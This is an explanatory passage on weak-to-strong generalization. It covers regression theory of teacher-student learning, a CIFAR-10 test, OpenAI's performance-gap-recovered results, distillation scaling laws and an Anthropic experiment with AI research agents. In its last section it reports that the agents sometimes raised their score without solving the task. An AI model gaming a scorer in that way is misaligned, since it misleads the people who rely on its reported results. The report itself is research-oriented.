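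Wu and colleagues contrast this with the negative result of Ildiz and colleagues and credit the difference to regularization and over-parameterization. The student in Ildiz and colleagues must fit its labels exactly, while the one in Wu and colleagues can use a penalty to filter out the teacher's noise. The two papers also make different comparisons. Ildiz and colleagues show that no teacher's labels give their student a better exponent than true labels do, whereas Wu and colleagues compare the student's exponent with its teacher's, so both results can hold. In the calculation above, the student's exponent rises from zero to 1/3, but a well-tuned model trained directly on the teacher's m true labels also has an exponent of 1/3.

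## What simulations, an image test and OpenAI's experiments show

Ildiz and colleagues checked their formulas on simulated data and ran one test on images. The simulated data come from the same Gaussian linear model that the theorems assume, so the simulations can show how accurate the formulas are for a limited number of features, but not whether neural networks behave the same way. The image test and OpenAI's experiments do use neural networks. In both, the student beats its teacher but not the true-label student, which is the opposite of the order in the masked-teacher result.

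### Simulated regression

To test the formula for a teacher that learns from data, Ildiz and colleagues fitted a teacher and then a student with p = 100 features. Both had the same number of examples, which ranged from 1 to 100. All true coefficients were 1, and the feature variances fell like i^(−α) with α = 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2. The measured errors agree well with the formula.

They also counted how many of 500 features the best mask keeps. For α = 1.5, 3 and 4.5, the limiting formula C₂n gives 1.12n, 0.92n and 0.90n. The actual counts are close to these values, and closer for larger α.

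The scaling plots use the power-law example from the previous section, with α = 2, β = 1.5 and n between 50 and 450. On logarithmic axes, a power law appears as a straight line whose steepness is the exponent. With p = 500, the plot is roughly straight for small n and bends as n nears p. With p = 5,000, it looks straight throughout, and Ildiz and colleagues consider this consistent with their scaling law.

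The error formula shows how large the effect of p is. Without noise, it gives these excess risks for the true-label student:

| | Unlimited features | p = 5,000 | p = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 50 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| n = 450 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.012 |
| Average exponent between them | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.6 |

The scaling law assumes there are always many more weak features beyond the nth. With n = 450 examples and p = 500 features, only 50 are left, and a student with noiseless labels has nearly enough data to determine every coefficient. Masking stops helping slightly earlier, once n passes about 430, because the best mask then keeps every feature. Even with p = 5,000, the average exponent is a fifth too high, so a plot that looks straight may still give the wrong exponent.

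### The image test

The image test used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The student was a pretrained ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with about 25 million parameters. Ildiz and colleagues fine-tuned it (trained it further) on labels from a much smaller network, the teacher. They tried three teachers, with 28,286, 58,342 and 127,094 parameters. Each time, the student classified the test images more accurately than its teacher, but less accurately than a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on the true labels.

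Ildiz and colleagues explain the second finding by saying that the small networks do not select features as the masking rule requires, but they did not test this explanation. The small networks are clearly not masked teachers, because a masked teacher is always at least as accurate as its student. But a small network also makes mistakes on the features it uses, so better feature selection might not have been enough to beat true labels. Testing the explanation would require defining strong and weak features for ResNet-50 and building a teacher that ignores only the weak ones.

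Their theory suggests another possible reason. The last layer of ResNet-50 computes its answer from 2,048 features. If fine-tuning mostly adjusted that layer, the 50,000 labels would far outnumber the coefficients for each class, and in that case no teacher's labels can work better than the true ones.

The student's lead over its teachers is also hard to interpret. The teachers appear to have labeled the same images they were trained on, whereas the theory assumes that the student's inputs are new to the teacher. Networks are usually more accurate on their training images than on new ones, so the labels were probably more accurate than the teachers' predictions on test images. This may explain part of the student's lead.

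### OpenAI's experiments

Burns and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2023 study by having the teacher label examples it had not trained on. They used models from the GPT-4 family whose initial training compute differed by seven orders of magnitude. For each task, they fine-tuned a small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a larger model on those labels.

Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

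PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (true-label student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

A PGR of 0 means that the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that it matches the true-label student. In almost every setting the PGR was positive, but it varied a lot between tasks:

| Task | What the model predicts | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | One of two answers, for example about sentiment, ethics or common sense | Above 20% even with very weak teachers, often above 50% for the largest students |
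| Chess puzzles | The best first move | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, up to more than 40% when teacher and student are close in size |
| Reward modeling | Which of two chatbot answers people preferred | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% |

The result for reward modeling matters most for the original problem, because a reward model turns human ratings into a training signal for the chatbot. Burns and colleagues concluded that human feedback alone would probably work poorly for superhuman models.

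PGR rose with the size of the student on the language datasets but fell on chess. Results on chess improved when the smallest model taught a slightly larger one, which taught a larger one, and so on up to the final student. In preliminary tests, this chain helped only a little on the language datasets and not at all in reward modeling.

Burns and colleagues got better results on language by adding a term to the training objective. This term, the confidence loss, rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions even when they contradict the teacher's labels. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. With a teacher at the level of GPT-2, a GPT-4 student performed nearly as well as GPT-3.5. For smaller students, however, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training, and no method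 worked well on all three kinds of task.

### How far the regression model matches these results

Burns and colleagues expected that a language model with unlimited teacher labels would copy its teacher exactly, as the regression student does, and they saw signs of this. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell, even during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best point would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points in reward modeling and 15 on the language datasets, but finding that point requires true labels. This fits Zeinalpour and Najafi's finding that a student sometimes stays ahead of its teacher only if the number of teacher labels is limited.

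The confidence loss reduced this overfitting, mainly because the student copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they have more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that the errors of smaller pretrained models may be hard for larger pretrained models to fit, at least with limited data.

But the language models had learned a great deal about the tasks before they saw any of the teacher's labels. On many of the tasks, the largest models did about as well with five examples in the prompt as after fine-tuning. The minimum-norm regression student has no such knowledge, so its gains have to come from the way it fits the labels.

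Burns and colleagues found much larger gains when fine-tuning changed the features than when they trained only a linear layer on fixed features. The regression model covers only the fixed-feature case.

### Why PGR fails for the masked teacher

PGR makes sense only if the true-label student is more accurate than the teacher. For a useful masked teacher the reverse is true, so the denominator is negative. The formula gives the same value for errors as for accuracies, which makes it easy to apply to the earlier examples:

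| Example | Teacher's error | Student's error | True-label student's error | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order Burns and colleagues expected | 10 | 7 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Masked teacher, two feature groups | 0.100 | 0.120 | 0.182 | 0.24 |
| Optimal teacher, α = 1.5 and β = 5 (relative errors) | 2 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Trained teacher, same number of labels as the student | 0.682 | 0.628 | 0.682 | Undefined |

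A PGR of 0.24 would normally mean that the student had closed about a quarter of the gap between its teacher and the ceiling. The masked teacher's student gets this score because it is less accurate than its teacher, and a more accurate student would score lower. The optimal teacher's student is more accurate than both its teacher and the true-label student, but it scores −1. In the last example, the teacher and the true-label student are equally accurate, so there is no gap to recover.

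The OpenAI results therefore neither confirm nor contradict the masking theorem, because the small GPT models were not the kind of teacher it describes. The experiments do show that small size alone doesn't make a model that kind of teacher.

### Distillation with more data and larger models

Language models can learn better from a teacher's labels than from true ones, but their teachers differ from masked teachers. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, or pieces of text. The student learned only from the teacher's probabilities for the next token, on text that the teacher had not seen. They measured the student's loss in predicting real text.

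Some students had a lower loss than their teachers. Busbridge and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss from its size, its number of training tokens and the teacher's loss. They chose a form in which, as in the regression model, the student's loss approaches the teacher's as the student's size and data grow without limit. The formula adds a positive amount to the teacher's loss, so it cannot reproduce the cases in which the student's loss is lower.

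Busbridge and colleagues also compared these students with models of the same size trained directly on the same number of tokens of real text. Distillation gave the better model when the number of tokens was modest and the teacher was well chosen, but with enough tokens, direct training always gave the better one. Larger students needed more tokens to reach that point. These comparisons leave out the computing power the teacher requires. If a developer has to train a teacher for only one student, spending all the computing power on direct training gives a better result.

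This resembles the regression result, in which teacher labels lose their advantage once n exceeds p, but the cause may be different. The teacher's probabilities are less noisy labels than the single next token in a real text, and the regression model rules out this advantage.

A closer parallel is what Busbridge and colleagues call the capacity gap, where making the teacher more accurate helps the student only up to a point and then makes it worse. They found that students have more trouble matching the predictions of better teachers. In the regression model, too, the most accurate teacher does not always produce the best student.

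### A search by AI agents

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents looked for better ways to train a strong model with a weak one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher and a 4-billion-parameter one as the student. The models had to predict which of two chat answers people prefer, much as in OpenAI's reward-modeling task. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97. *Automated Alignment Researchers*, Anthropic's shorter account of the experiment, puts the cost at about $18,000.

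The agents' methods did more than train the student on all of the teacher's labels, and two of them use what the student already knows to decide which labels to trust. One, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how reliable the teacher is on each example and combines the teacher's label with the student's initial judgment. The other, with a PGR of 0.75, scores each label partly by how well it fits the student's internal representation of the examples, and trains the student on the best-scoring half.

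The score of 0.97 probably overstates how well the methods work in general. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and they sometimes found ways to raise their score without solving the task. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on new datasets, which involved checking mathematical answers and computer code. The best method worked on both, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on code. They also applied the method that had scored 0.78 to Claude Sonnet 4.0, a much larger model, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect they did not draw out the larger model's own judgments well enough, since they tried only one simple way of asking for them.
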